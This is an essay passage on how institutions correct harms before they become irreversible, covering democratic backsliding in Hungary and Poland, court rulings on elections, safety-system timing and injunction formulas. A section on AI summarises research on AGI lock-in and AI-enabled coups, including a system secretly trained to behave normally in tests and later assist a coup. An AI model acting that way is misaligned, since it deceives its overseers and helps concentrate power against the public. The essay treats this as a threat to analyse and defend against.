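Easterbrook was mainly worried about precedents, however, and a remedy for one company need not last nearly as long. If Mehta is wrong to make Google share its data, Google can stop when the order expires after six years. A mistaken breakup would be much harder to reverse, for the same reasons that a merger is. Easterbrook's argument is therefore a stronger objection to breakups than to temporary orders to share data or open up a product. A court that is unsure whether a market will recover by itself can try a temporary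 order while rivals still have a chance of catching up.

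## Correcting power that controls its own correction

Power is entrenched when it has gained the means to prevent its own removal or correction. Google can appeal against Judge Mehta's order, but it can't replace him. A government that breaks the law can sometimes replace the judge, the officials who count the votes and the police chief who would have to make the arrests. The neighbour in the flooded cellar case waits about as long for a ruling however deep the water gets, because the flooding doesn't slow the court. An entrenching government makes the correction lag longer as it takes more power, and its rule can become close to irreversible without any single event as final as a death.

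### How a government disables its correctors

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, uses ratings from several thousand experts to score how democratic countries are. Its *Democracy Report 2026* counts 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025, including some dictatorships that were getting harsher. The areas that worsened in these countries match the four parts of the correction lag fairly well.

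| Part of the lag | What worsened | Countries, out of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Government censorship of the media | 32 |
| Detection | Repression of civil society groups | 30 |
| Attribution | Parliament's ability to investigate the government | 20 |
| Decision | Independence of the body that runs elections | 25 |
| Execution | Impartiality of the civil service | 21 |

According to V-Dem's January 2025 policy brief *U-turns*, governments typically attack the media and civil society first. This order makes sense for a government that wants to avoid correction, because people don't sue over an abuse or vote against it if they have never heard of it.

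*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) describes how governments put loyalists in powerful posts, pass laws that weaken the checks on their power, and break the rules where that is quicker. Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) did all three after it won the 2015 election. A law of January 2016 let the treasury minister hire and fire the heads of public radio and television, and dozens of journalists and managers lost their jobs or resigned under pressure over the following months. PiS also refused to recognise judges whom the outgoing government had appointed to the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that can strike down laws, and gave their seats to loyalists.

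A government can gain a majority on a court sooner by adding seats. Suppose a constitutional court has 11 judges and one retires each year. A ruling party that fills every vacancy with a loyalist needs six years to get a majority, so the old judges will still outnumber the loyalists in any dispute over the next election in year four. If the party adds four seats and fills them at once, it needs eight loyalists out of 15 and has them after four years. Hungary's parliament enlarged its constitutional court from 11 judges to 15 in 2011, the year after Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament.

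New election rules can also protect a government from the voters. The Nation's *Hungary and the End of Politics* describes how Fidesz built its rules for the 2014 election from those of ordinary democracies. It took Germany's way of drawing districts, Britain's system of giving each district to the candidate with the most votes, and a common formula that favours big parties when sharing out the remaining seats. No other country had the whole combination, but the government could answer a complaint about any one rule by pointing to a country that used it.

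This makes it hard to say when the harm begins. The first 737 MAX crash gave officials a clear event to investigate. A partisan appointment or a new media law may be harmless, and many governments make such changes without becoming autocracies. But if people wait for clear proof, the judges who would have acted on it may be gone by the time it arrives.

### What a court can do about an election

An independent court can correct a flawed election if it acts before the winner is established in office. Kenya voted on 8 August 2017, and the electoral commission declared President Uhuru Kenyatta the winner with 54%. The constitution gives a challenger seven days to file a petition and the Supreme Court fourteen days to decide it. On 1 September the judges annulled the election by four votes to two, because the commission had not followed the law in transmitting and checking the results. The rerun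 took place on 26 October, 79 days after the first vote.

The rerun of Kenya's 2017 presidential election restored less than its speed suggests. The opposition leader, Raila Odinga, withdrew because he did not trust the electoral commission to do better the second time. President Uhuru Kenyatta won 98% of the vote, but turnout fell from nearly 80% to about 39%. Kenyatta had called the judges crooks after they annulled the first result. The day before the rerun, the Supreme Court was due to hear a request to postpone it, but only two of its seven judges turned up, too few to sit. Gunmen had shot and wounded the deputy chief justice's bodyguard the previous evening.

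Romania's Constitutional Court acted faster still when it annulled the first round of a presidential election on 6 December 2024, twelve days after the vote and two days before the run-off. It cited alleged Russian interference in favour of Călin Georgescu, the surprise leader. In March 2025 the authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun, and in May voters elected Nicușor Dan. Most voters accepted Dan as president, but many of Georgescu's supporters thought the annulment itself had stolen the election.

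Their suspicion of such a power was reasonable in general, because a court that can annul a corrupted election can also annul an honest one. V-Dem recounts that in August 2024 Thailand's Constitutional Court dissolved the party that had won the previous year's election and banned its leaders from politics for ten years. How well annulment works as a correction depends on the court's independence, which an entrenching government tries to remove.

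Judges can do much less once the winners have taken office. In 2021 Alabama adopted a map of seven congressional districts, only one with a Black majority, although about 27% of the state's people are Black. On 24 January 2022 three federal judges found that the map very probably broke the Voting Rights Act and ordered a new one. Two weeks later the US Supreme Court voted five to four to put their order on hold. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that federal courts should not change election rules shortly before an election, and absentee voting in the primaries was then seven weeks away.

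Because the Supreme Court suspended the lower court's order, Alabama held its 2022 election under the disputed map. Sixteen months after the suspension, in June 2023, the Supreme Court upheld the lower court's finding. The seven winners stayed in office until January 2025, in a House of Representatives that Republicans held by only 222 seats to 213, so even one seat mattered. Alabama used a new map for the 2024 election but did not rerun the 2022 one, and the laws that Congress passed in the meantime remained in force.

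American judges occasionally order an early election, as an appeals court did in *Bell v. Southwell*, but they are much more reluctant to order one for a whole legislature. In 2016 three federal judges ordered special elections in North Carolina after finding that 28 state legislative districts were unlawful. The Supreme Court threw out the order the next year because the judges had not weighed the disruption carefully enough, and the legislators finished their terms.

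Kenya's judges could act in time largely because the constitution set them a deadline. The Alabama case had no such deadline, and the approaching election became a reason to keep the map in place.

### How often countries come back

Courts cannot undo a decade of government. Once a ruling party has weakened the courts and the electoral commission, correction depends mostly on voters, protesters and the party's own mistakes. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) counts how often countries have reversed a move toward autocracy since 1900.

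The researchers used V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. They classify a country as autocratising if its score begins to fall with a drop of at least 0.01 in one year and falls by at least 0.10 in total. They count a turnaround if a recovery of at least 0.10 begins within five years of the end of the fall. Argentina's recovery after the 1966 coup qualifies, since its score fell from 0.52 to 0.1 and was back at 0.57 by 1974. Its recovery from the dictatorship of 1976 to 1983 is excluded because it began six years after the fall ended.

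By 2022, 204 episodes of autocratisation had ended, and 98 of them (48%) had been reversed. The share was 42% up to 1994 (66 of 158) and 70% since then (32 of 46). In 93% of the reversals, the country's democracy score returned to roughly its earlier level or exceeded it.

The 70% is probably too high because it counts only finished episodes. A slide that people reverse quickly soon enters the count, while one that drags on is left out, and 40 were still under way in 2022. Nord and colleagues suggest that about 28 of those could turn around if the trend continued. If none did, the recent share would drop to 37%.

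The five-year rule makes the count too pessimistic in another way. It classifies Chile under Augusto Pinochet and the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos as lasting autocracies, but both countries became democracies again, Chile after almost 17 years of military rule. Both autocracies were reversible in the long run, but democracy returned too late for the people the regimes killed and for people who were already 60 when the regimes began.

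Among countries that were democracies when the slide began, V-Dem found that democracy broke down in roughly 80% of cases. In 46% of all cases, it broke down and then recovered. Countries that reversed the slide typically stopped it about four years after it started and had reversed it by about year six. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down had returned to its earlier level if the slide lasted more than ten years.

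V-Dem concludes that opponents should act within one electoral cycle. That is sensible advice, although the ten-year figure doesn't prove that delay causes the damage. Governments that stay in control for ten years may have been the strongest from the start, and an early challenge to them might also have failed.

Bianchi and colleagues object that many of these recoveries are neither democratic nor lasting. Of the 68 cases between 1900 and 2022 in which a country returned to about its old score, 36 began and ended below 0.5, their threshold for democracy. They then looked only at the recoveries that ended in democracy, 19 before 1994 and 21 after, and called a recovery enduring if the score fell by no more than 0.05 over the next five years.

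Most of the earlier recoveries endured. Only two of the later ones did, in Mali and Malawi, and both countries dropped below the line in the sixth year. The article reports that 81.8% of the earlier recoveries and 10.5% of the later ones endured, but these figures don't match its own counts. Five of the later recoveries also ended in 2022, too recently to judge. Without those five, two of 16 endured, which is still a very poor record.

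The test is strict, however. A country that recovers to 0.70 and slips to 0.64 fails it, but V-Dem would not record a new slide until the score had fallen to 0.60. Some of the 14 failures may therefore be small dips, but others are plainly more serious. Nord and colleagues open their paper with Zambia, where Hakainde Hichilema beat an increasingly authoritarian president in 2021. By 2025 V-Dem again classed Zambia, a borderline case, as an electoral autocracy, meaning a country that holds multiparty elections without enough freedom to make them democratic.

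Bianchi and colleagues think recoveries fade partly because the old government's appointees stay on and partly because new leaders find their predecessors' powers useful. Foreign governments also put less pressure on new leaders than they did in the 1990s. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 by promising to limit its powers, but loyalists of his predecessor, Mahinda Rajapaksa, still filled many of the institutions Sirisena meant to reform. Three years later, Sirisena dismissed the prime minister and tried to install Rajapaksa in the job.

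### Poland and Hungary

A government that inherits captured institutions can follow due process, in which case the old appointees may block it for years, or it can force them out quickly and weaken the rules it promised to restore. Poland has mostly had the first problem and Hungary the second.

Donald Tusk's coalition defeated PiS in October 2023 but lacked the three-fifths parliamentary majority needed to override a veto by President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally. When the coalition passed two bills to reform the Constitutional Tribunal, Duda used his veto powers and the Tribunal itself against them, Bianchi and colleagues report. In June 2025 another candidate backed by PiS, Karol Nawrocki, won the presidency. Poland's score on V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, which also covers courts and other limits on the government, has still risen substantially, by 0.228 since 2022, but it remains below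 its 2015 level.

Orbán had governed Hungary for 16 years, well past V-Dem's ten-year mark, and V-Dem still classed the country as an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025. On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated him, winning 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, according to n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026). Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, points out that Tisza won 70% of the seats with 54% of the vote, almost exactly the bonus that Orbán's Fidesz had received in 2022. Tisza thus benefited from the same rules that had magnified Orbán's victories.

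Magyar needed 133 seats to change the constitution. With nine fewer, he would have been in much the same position as Tusk, facing an Orbán-era president who could send new laws to an Orbán-era constitutional court.

In June the new majority limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past service, which bars Orbán from returning to the post, according to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026). On 13 July it voted 139 to six for an amendment to remove the president, Tamás Sulyok, while Fidesz boycotted the session. ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026) reports that the government had also suspended the public broadcaster's news service and closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's opponents considered a tool for intimidating critics. Sulyok stepped down within a week, saying he'd had no choice but to approve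 the amendment, according to The Irish Times' *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026).

Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) criticised the plan for lacking due process. It agreed that Magyar had a mandate to undo the stacking of state institutions, but noted that the public had only five days to comment on the amendment and that the constitution already provided for impeachment. The amendment also made constitutional judges retire at 70, which would end the term of the court's president, Péter Polt. Human Rights Watch compared this with Fidesz's 2011 decision to make judges retire at 62, which the EU's highest court found unlawful in 2012.

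The complaint about the five days is stronger than the one about impeachment. Impeachment would have gone before the Constitutional Court, whose president the government also wanted to remove, so telling Magyar to use it comes close to requiring the old system's permission to replace it. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, calls the dismissals of Sulyok and Polt perilous but necessary. Hanson (2026), in *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?*, reports that many Hungarians support the reversal, while analysts warn of a backlash. Sadurski worries that Magyar is using Fidesz's own methods, and the next party to win two-thirds of the seats could use them again.

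Hungary is good evidence that a government can control much of the press and pack the courts for 16 years and still lose power in an election. It does not yet show that democracy can be restored afterwards, because under Bianchi and colleagues' test the recovery cannot count as enduring before 2031.

### Whether AI could make entrenchment last

Orbán lost because enough people voted against him and officials counted their votes. Even dictators who ignore elections need soldiers, police officers and clerks to follow orders. Several researchers argue that AI could remove this dependence.

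*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) considers the most extreme outcome. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do practically all the mental work that people do. Regimes have so far decayed from within because leaders die, successors want something else and officials change their minds. AGI systems need not die, and their owners could store many copies of a system that understands the regime's goals, compare the copies for errors, and replace any that had drifted. The paper concludes that an institution that used AGI in this way could pursue the same goals for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

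The argument that AGI could make lasting lock-in feasible depends on the premise that engineers will be able to make AGI pursue chosen goals reliably. Nobody can guarantee this now, but failure would not necessarily prevent lock-in, because systems with the wrong goals might protect those goals just as well. A better objection is that an institution seeking lock-in would have to start with enough power to withstand every competitor. A regime entrenched in one country would still face other countries with AGI of their own. Even if lasting lock-in is feasible, that does not establish how likely anyone is to get that far ahead or to agree to it.

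*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group might take power. Much can depend on the people who receive the orders, as it did recently in South Korea. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to parliament. About two and a half hours later, 190 lawmakers who had got inside voted to end it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it gave some of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

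*AI-Enabled Coups* assumes that AI will become able to replace such people. A head of state could deploy military robots that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a system to serve them. It would behave normally in tests, then help with a coup once the government was using it. A few people might also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup or break into military networks.

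A government that buys AI soldiers can decide whom they obey. An AI soldier trained to refuse unlawful orders can't be bribed and has no family to threaten, so it might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules of this kind, along with audits for secret loyalties. This argument is persuasive if independent people write the AI soldiers' instructions and can check them before human soldiers are replaced. But these safeguards do little against a secret loyalty that the audits miss, because the first clear sign of it might be a coup.

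*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone planning a coup. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need people. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and military service has to keep them reasonably content, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI takes over most of the work, this pressure weakens, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. People would still have votes, but less money and less ability to strike, and AI would produce much of what they read before voting. The harm might have no identifiable starting date, so even detecting it would be slow.

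The premise is that people have influence mainly because they are needed. Oil states are a rough test, since their governments can live on oil revenue without taxing their citizens much. Saudi Arabia, which V-Dem classes as a closed autocracy, fits the premise. Norway doesn't, because it has been rich in oil for half a century and is still a liberal democracy. Institutions can evidently outlast the dependence that helped to create them. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and the government still needed Norwegians to do nearly all the other work in the country, including journalism, policing and counting votes.

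## Working out how long correction may take

V-Dem draws on more than a century of past cases to advise resisting a slide into autocracy within one electoral cycle, which implies a tolerable delay of four or five years. Most harms have no such record, so the limit has to be worked out from how the harm develops. Engineers who design safety systems for chemical plants have long done this, and most of their method also works for courts and regulators.

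### Process safety time

Suppose the pump that cools a chemical reactor fails. The reactor heats up, the reaction runs out of control and the vessel bursts. Engineers call the time from the failure to the burst the "process safety time". EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, defines it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event "if the safety function is not performed". Here, the safety function might consist of a temperature sensor, a small computer that compares the reading with a fixed limit, and a valve that lets in a chemical to stop the reaction.

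The whole sequence must finish before the vessel bursts, and a common rule of thumb allows it half the process safety time. *Interlock System Response Time*, a short guide to automatic shutdown systems, justifies the rule by the uncertainty in the process safety time itself. In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, Dearden (2022) instead justifies a margin by the way equipment slows with age, as valves stick and sensors get dirty. Over ten years, the half rule allows for a system that gets about 7% slower every year. Dearden calls the rule "somewhat arbitrary" because it ignores what the equipment is and what it does. An electrical switch that hardly slows could safely use about 95% of the time, while a valve on a dirty pipe may need the full margin.

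### When the clock starts

Suppose the pump fails at noon, the sensor reaches the temperature that triggers the safety function at 12:06, and the vessel bursts at 12:07. The process safety time is seven minutes, so the half rule seems to allow the safety function three and a half minutes. But the function can't start until 12:06, which leaves it only one minute. If it took three and a half minutes, it would finish two and a half minutes after the burst.

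This trap is the main reason the definition is disputed. Ed Marszal sits on the committee that maintains IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries. In a January 2025 podcast from the consultancy Kenexis, he said that the next edition would state its requirement in terms of "maximum equipment response time" (MERT), which starts when the sensor reaches its trigger point. The committee will also keep the old term because so many people use it. The new term is not quite settled either, since Kenexis' *Determining Process Safety Time (now MERT) Focus on Fired Heater Applications* expands MERT as "maximum event response time". Dearden keeps the old term but measures from the trigger point. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) keeps the old meaning and divides the period into the time until the trigger and the time left for the response.

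Engineers also differ about when the period ends. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes a definition from IEC 61508, a more general standard, in which the period ends when action must be complete to prevent the event. That can be earlier than the event, as when a driver one metre from a wall hasn't hit it yet but can no longer brake in time. The earlier point is the right one to use for irreversible harm, because restoration can become impossible well before the loss is complete.

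Car makers have an equivalent called the fault tolerant time interval, which runs from a fault to the hazardous event it causes. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that the car must detect the fault and enter a safe state before this interval ends. If many components share this work, their delays add up. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) applies the same idea to computer services and defines the interval as the minimum time from a fault to a possible failure.

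The car makers' term is also used confusingly. *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* (2023), a paper on processors for spacecraft, uses it for the time a system takes to detect a fault, respond and return to safety. The limit was meant to be the time the system has to do this, and no response can exceed a limit defined as the time it takes.

### From reactors to courts

The same condition for correcting a harm while restoration is still possible is:

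detection + attribution + decision + execution < time to irreversibility − margin

Both sides are measured from when the harm starts, so any period in which nobody could have noticed it counts as part of detection. Measuring from the first visible sign also works, as long as the hidden period is subtracted from both sides. Subtracting it from only the left side repeats the reactor mistake.

The slowest step usually differs from case to case. Marszal's standard specification for a plant allows one second for the sensor, one for the computer and eight for the valve, because valves move at only about an inch per second. In a court case, carrying out the decision may take almost no time. A bank can freeze an account within a second of receiving the order, but getting the order can take months. In the flooded cellar case, the court's decision took nine of the almost eleven months, so faster plastering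 would have saved little time.

Marszal is scathing about engineers who specify only a total time for the whole system, because the company that makes the valve needs to know how long the valve may take. Separate limits are useful for institutions too. A judge told only that correction must take no more than three days can't tell how much of that time is available for a hearing.

The margin should reflect how much slower correction might get. Dearden's reasoning about ageing valves also applies to courts, though the figures do not. If a court's backlog makes cases take 7% longer each year, they will take about twice as long in ten years, and a plan that only just works now will fail long before then. The margin has to be even larger if the government is trying to weaken the court.

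### Harm that doubles

Suppose a fault in a bank's payment software puts wrong balances in 100 accounts. Each wrong account spreads errors to the accounts it pays, so the number of wrong accounts doubles every day. The bank can reconstruct up to 10,000 accounts from old statements. Beyond that, the errors are too tangled for anyone to work out who owned what.

time to irreversibility = doubling time × log₂(10,000 ÷ 100)

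The logarithm counts how many doublings it takes to multiply the harm by 100, which is about 6.6. So the bank's customers have 6.6 days, and the half rule leaves 3.3 days for correction. If the bank denies the fault and a regulator needs a judge to stop the software, the regulator might allow 12 hours to notice the errors, 24 to trace them to the bank, 24 for the judge to rule and 12 for the engineers to stop the software. That adds up to three days, just within the 3.3-day limit.

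Now suppose the bank's payments, and the errors in them, move 24 times as fast. The number of wrong accounts then doubles every hour. The accounts can be restored only for the first 6.6 hours, and the half rule leaves 3.3 hours. Automatic monitoring might cut detection to minutes, and the engineers might stop the software with one command. But the judge still needs 24 hours, more than three times as long as the accounts can be restored.

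The half rule protects more than it seems to when harm grows like this, because only 1,000 accounts are wrong after half the time and the other 9,000 go wrong in the second half.

It also matters which estimate is wrong. If the bank can reconstruct 20,000 accounts rather than 10,000, the regulator gains only one doubling, a day in the slow version and an hour in the fast one. If the errors double twice as fast as expected, the regulator loses half the time. The growth rate therefore deserves the most careful measurement. The pattern of growth matters too, since a fault that corrupted a steady 100 accounts a day would take more than three months to reach 10,000.

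The COVID-19 pandemic put governments in a similar position. *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2020) estimated from European data that cases at first doubled about every three days, and that restrictions typically took nine days to show an effect. In the UK, daily confirmed cases rose about eightfold in the nine days after the government told people with symptoms to isolate themselves. Doubling the number of hospital beds, an enormous effort, would have made room for only three more days of growth. The paper argues that the doubling time and the delay were more useful for deciding when to act than precise estimates of how many people each patient infects.

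In *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, Casella (2020) used the delay to derive a rule for when to act. In Italy, active cases peaked at about eight times the number reported when the government imposed its lockdown, and in France at about ten times. If a country has 5,000 intensive care beds and 4% of active cases need one, its hospitals can cope with 125,000 active cases. If active cases will peak at eight times the number reported at lockdown, the government has to act before it counts 15,600, when seven out of eight beds will still be empty and a lockdown may look excessive.

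The regulator can work backwards in the same way. In the slow version of the bank example, it takes two and a half days after someone notices the problem to trace the fault, get the order and stop the software. The number of wrong accounts grows almost sixfold in that time, so the alarm has to go off before about 1,770 accounts are wrong, even with no safety margin.

An earlier alarm leaves more time but is more likely to be false. PTQ describes engineers facing the same problem at a refinery's steam plant, where an unnecessary shutdown was costly. They used a lower trigger point with a delay, so that the ordinary controls could recover from a minor failure before the safety system shut the plant down. A regulator could likewise open an investigation at 200 accounts and ask for the order only if the number was still rising six hours later, as long as it counts those six hours as part of the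 lag.

### Correcting a harm bit by bit

So far we have assumed that a single order stops the harm completely. Correction is often more gradual. A regulator deals with the cases it knows about, puts in more effort when there are more of them, and relies on figures that are already out of date.

Write x for the amount of harm, a for the rate at which it grows, and τ for the delay. At any moment, the correction removes harm at a rate of k times the amount that existed τ days earlier:

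rate of change of x = a × x(now) − k × x(τ days ago)

If the harm changes fairly slowly, its size τ days ago was roughly its present size minus τ times its rate of change. Putting that into the equation and collecting terms gives:

(1 − kτ) × rate of change of x = (a − k) × x

Even without a delay, the correction can reduce the harm only if it is stronger than the growth, so k must be larger than a. The right-hand side is then negative, and the harm shrinks only if 1 − kτ is positive, which means k must be smaller than 1/τ. Both conditions can hold only if a is smaller than 1/τ, so aτ must be less than 1.

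This shortcut is approximate for any particular k, but its limit on aτ is exact. Once the delay reaches 1/a, no proportional correction of this kind, however strong, can stabilise the harm, as Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) show in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, a paper in control theory, the mathematics of steering systems. Harm growing at rate a doubles every 0.69/a days, so the limit is about 1.44 doubling times.

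More forceful correction makes the problem worse because it leaves less room for delay. If harm doubles daily, a correction twice as strong as the growth works only if the delay is under about 21 hours. A correction five times as strong needs a delay under 10 hours. A forceful regulator working from old figures keeps cutting after the harm has fallen and eases off just as the harm returns, so the swings get bigger each time.

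The limit doesn't apply to a complete stop. If the judge orders the bank to switch off the software, nobody has to keep adjusting anything, and the order works as long as it arrives before restoration ends. Casella found the same difference in epidemics, where a strict, early lockdown could succeed despite a long delay, but adjusting restrictions to keep cases at a chosen level might fail.

Prediction can also get around the limit. Kunisch and Rodrigues design corrections based on a forecast of the system's state when the correction will take effect. This needs a good model of how the harm grows. An epidemic or a software fault may be regular enough to model this way, but an organisation that changes its behaviour when a regulator approaches probably isn't.

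In other respects the simple model allows too much delay, because it assumes that the growth rate is constant and that the regulator knows how much a given effort will achieve. Casella allowed for uncertainty about the effect of restrictions and found that the delay should be less than about 0.225 doubling times. In the four countries studied, growth had already slowed before the full lockdowns took effect, but cases were still doubling every four to six days, and the delays were 9 to 12 days. Casella admits that no theorem extends this limit to every policy, but the gap is so wide that the conclusion hardly depends on the exact figure.

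The model also has no point of irreversibility. A stable correction could still let the number of wrong accounts exceed 10,000 before bringing it down, so a gradual correction has to be stable and also keep the number from exceeding 10,000.

| | Harm doubles every day | Harm doubles every hour |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 100 to 10,000 accounts | 6.6 days | 6.6 hours |
| Longest lag under the half rule | 3.3 days | 3.3 hours |
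| Longest delay for gradual correction, in theory | 35 hours | 87 minutes |
| The same with Casella's allowance for uncertainty | 5.4 hours | 14 minutes |

### The chance of being late

Nobody knows these times exactly. Kenexis complains that engineers calculate process safety time to a tenth of a second from assumptions that can make the answer wrong by orders of magnitude. Marszal prefers a rough limit that the response must not exceed. Another approach is to account for the uncertainty by calculating how often correction would come too late.

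Nuclear safety analysts estimate how long power plant crews may need to correct a problem. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, notes that crews react differently to a fire and that some people work less comfortably in a breathing mask that obscures their view. One drill therefore doesn't show how long the next crew will need. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, warn that a single figure for the time required can hide the risk that a crew will need more time than it has. They use the NRC's method, which compares the range of times a crew might need with the range of times it might have.

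Suppose the regulator in the bank example thinks restoration might end after 4 days (a 25% chance), 7 days (50%) or 10 days (25%). Correction usually takes 3 days and sometimes 5. But in one case out of five, the bank persuades a higher court to suspend the order while it appeals, and correction takes 11 days.

| Correction lag | Chance of this lag | Chance that restoration has ended by then | Chance of both |
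|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 days | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |
| 11 days | 20% | 100% | 20% |

The regulator will be late 27.5% of the time, even though correction takes 5.2 days on average and restoration remains possible for 7 days on average. Making the three-day cases faster would not help, since they are never late. If the appeal court dealt with the suspended cases in 5 days, the chance of being late would fall to 12.5%.

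The calculation assumes that the two times are independent, which may be wrong. Errors that spread quickly could also be harder to trace. The chance of being late could be as high as 45% if the 5-day lags tended to happen when restoration ended after 4 days, and would be 20% if the two never coincided. The two times are clearly linked in the case of an entrenching government.

A regulator can estimate the range of lags from past cases or by asking people who have handled them. This can be a small project. Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, describe a two-and-a-half-hour workshop where six specialists discussed how to estimate such times for nuclear plants. The time to irreversibility is usually harder to estimate, because people seldom let a harm run its course to learn when it becomes permanent.

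### Where estimates go wrong

The time available for correction starts running when the harm begins, but it is easy to count from when someone discovers it. If the regulator learns of the bank's errors on the third day, 800 accounts are already wrong and 3.6 days remain. A regulator that thinks it still has the full 6.6 days may plan a five-day response and finish on day eight. Specialists can also leave the starting point unclear. In January 2008, someone reviewing a draft in the NRC's files asked whether a limit of about 30 minutes ran from "time of event initiation" or "time of event indication". In the early months of COVID-19, Pellis and colleagues found that the average time from infection to hospital was at least nine days in almost every place they studied, so infections had multiplied about eightfold before the first of those patients appeared in the figures.

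An average interval can mislead even when it is measured from the right moment. The 737 MAX analysis predicted about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, which suggested an average of years between them, but the second crash came 132 days after the first. If crashes happen at random and average one every three years, the chance of another within 132 days is about 11%.

Engineers avoid the problem on the response side by adding up the longest time each component is guaranteed to take. Analog Devices cites a standard for industrial networks that accepts measurements only as a check on this worst-case calculation. Courts rarely guarantee a maximum, although Kenya's constitution sets one for disputes over presidential elections. Without a guaranteed maximum, the time within which, say, 19 out of 20 corrections in similar cases took effect is a better figure than the average.

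The words "took effect" matter because many estimates stop at the first ruling. The losing side may then appeal, get the order suspended or delay complying, as El Paso did for most of the 17 years it kept its rival. If higher courts suspend one order in five until it is too late, the chance of failure is at least 20%, however quickly the first judge rules.

The hardest error to catch is passing a threshold without noticing it. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, a market locks in when one product leads by 11 buyers, which takes 121 buyers on average. At that point the leader has 66 customers and its rival has 55. A regulator looking at market shares would see a healthy contest, 55% against 45%, and might wait for the leader to reach 80%. By then the chance to reopen the market easily would be long gone. The regulator has to ask what would keep later buyers with the leader, and how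 large a lead would make that matter.

However, research on climate models has found that a system pushed past its tipping point can still return if the push is small and brief enough. The size of the overshoot multiplied by the square of its duration has to stay below a limit that depends on the system. If an ice sheet could survive one unit of excess warming for ten years, it could survive four units for only five years. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) extends this rule to linked systems, such as an Atlantic current whose collapse pushes the Amazon rainforest towards its own tipping point.

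The rule holds only for small, slow overshoots of one common kind of tipping point, and markets and governments may not follow it. If they do, a regulator that has already missed a threshold still has good reason to act quickly, because halving the time spent beyond the threshold would help as much as cutting the size of the overshoot by three-quarters.

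## Deciding whether to act before the facts are settled

If the harm would become irreversible before anyone could establish the facts, someone has to decide without them. The regulator in the bank example has about three days, and the bank may spend all of them denying that its software is at fault. If the judge stops the software and it turns out to be sound, customers will have been unable to pay their rent for no reason, but if she lets it run and it is faulty, nobody may ever work out who owned what.

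### Comparing two mistakes

A preliminary injunction is an order that binds one side until the court has decided the case. In 1978 the law professor John Leubsdorf argued that a judge should use such orders to minimise the irreparable harm to whichever side turns out to be in the right. The appeals judge Richard Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, turned this into a formula. A judge should grant the order only if

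P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the chance that the plaintiff wins at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it.

Suppose a developer is about to knock down an old house, and a woman who grew up there says her uncle left it to her. The judge thinks she has a 40% chance of winning. The house would sell for £400,000, which the developer could pay in damages. Her attachment to it is worth another £150,000 to her, which damages would not cover. A year's delay would cost the developer £40,000 that he could not recover.

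- Expected cost of refusing the order: 0.4 × £150,000 = £60,000
- Expected cost of granting it: 0.6 × £40,000 = £24,000

The judge should stop the demolition even though the woman will probably lose, because she needs only a better than 21% chance of winning. If the developer were too poor to pay damages, the £400,000 would also count as irreparable, and a 7% chance would be enough.

In Posner's own case, the harm counted as irreparable mainly because of insolvency. Hospital Products, a small maker of surgical staplers, had dropped its distributor, which was left with unsold stock worth between $10 million and almost $30 million. A court had ordered the company to keep the distributor on until trial. The order could do lasting damage too, since Hospital Products filed for bankruptcy two months later and might not survive until the trial. But the distributor had posted a $5 million bond to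 cover the company's losses if the order proved mistaken, and Posner upheld the injunction. Bray points out that a defendant can sometimes avoid an injunction by posting a bond of its own. A bond from the developer could compensate the woman for the price of the house but not for her attachment to it.

Posner wrote that he was not offering "a new legal standard", only a summary of what judges already weighed. Laycock objected that the letters in the formula stand for ranges of possible developments, which no single number can represent. He would have judges compare a strong case with a weak one, or severe harm with slight harm. The £150,000 is hard to defend, but the judge can instead work out how much the woman's attachment would have to be worth to justify the order. At a 40% chance of winning, the answer is more than £60,000, and it is easier to decide whether her attachment is worth that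 much than to value it exactly.

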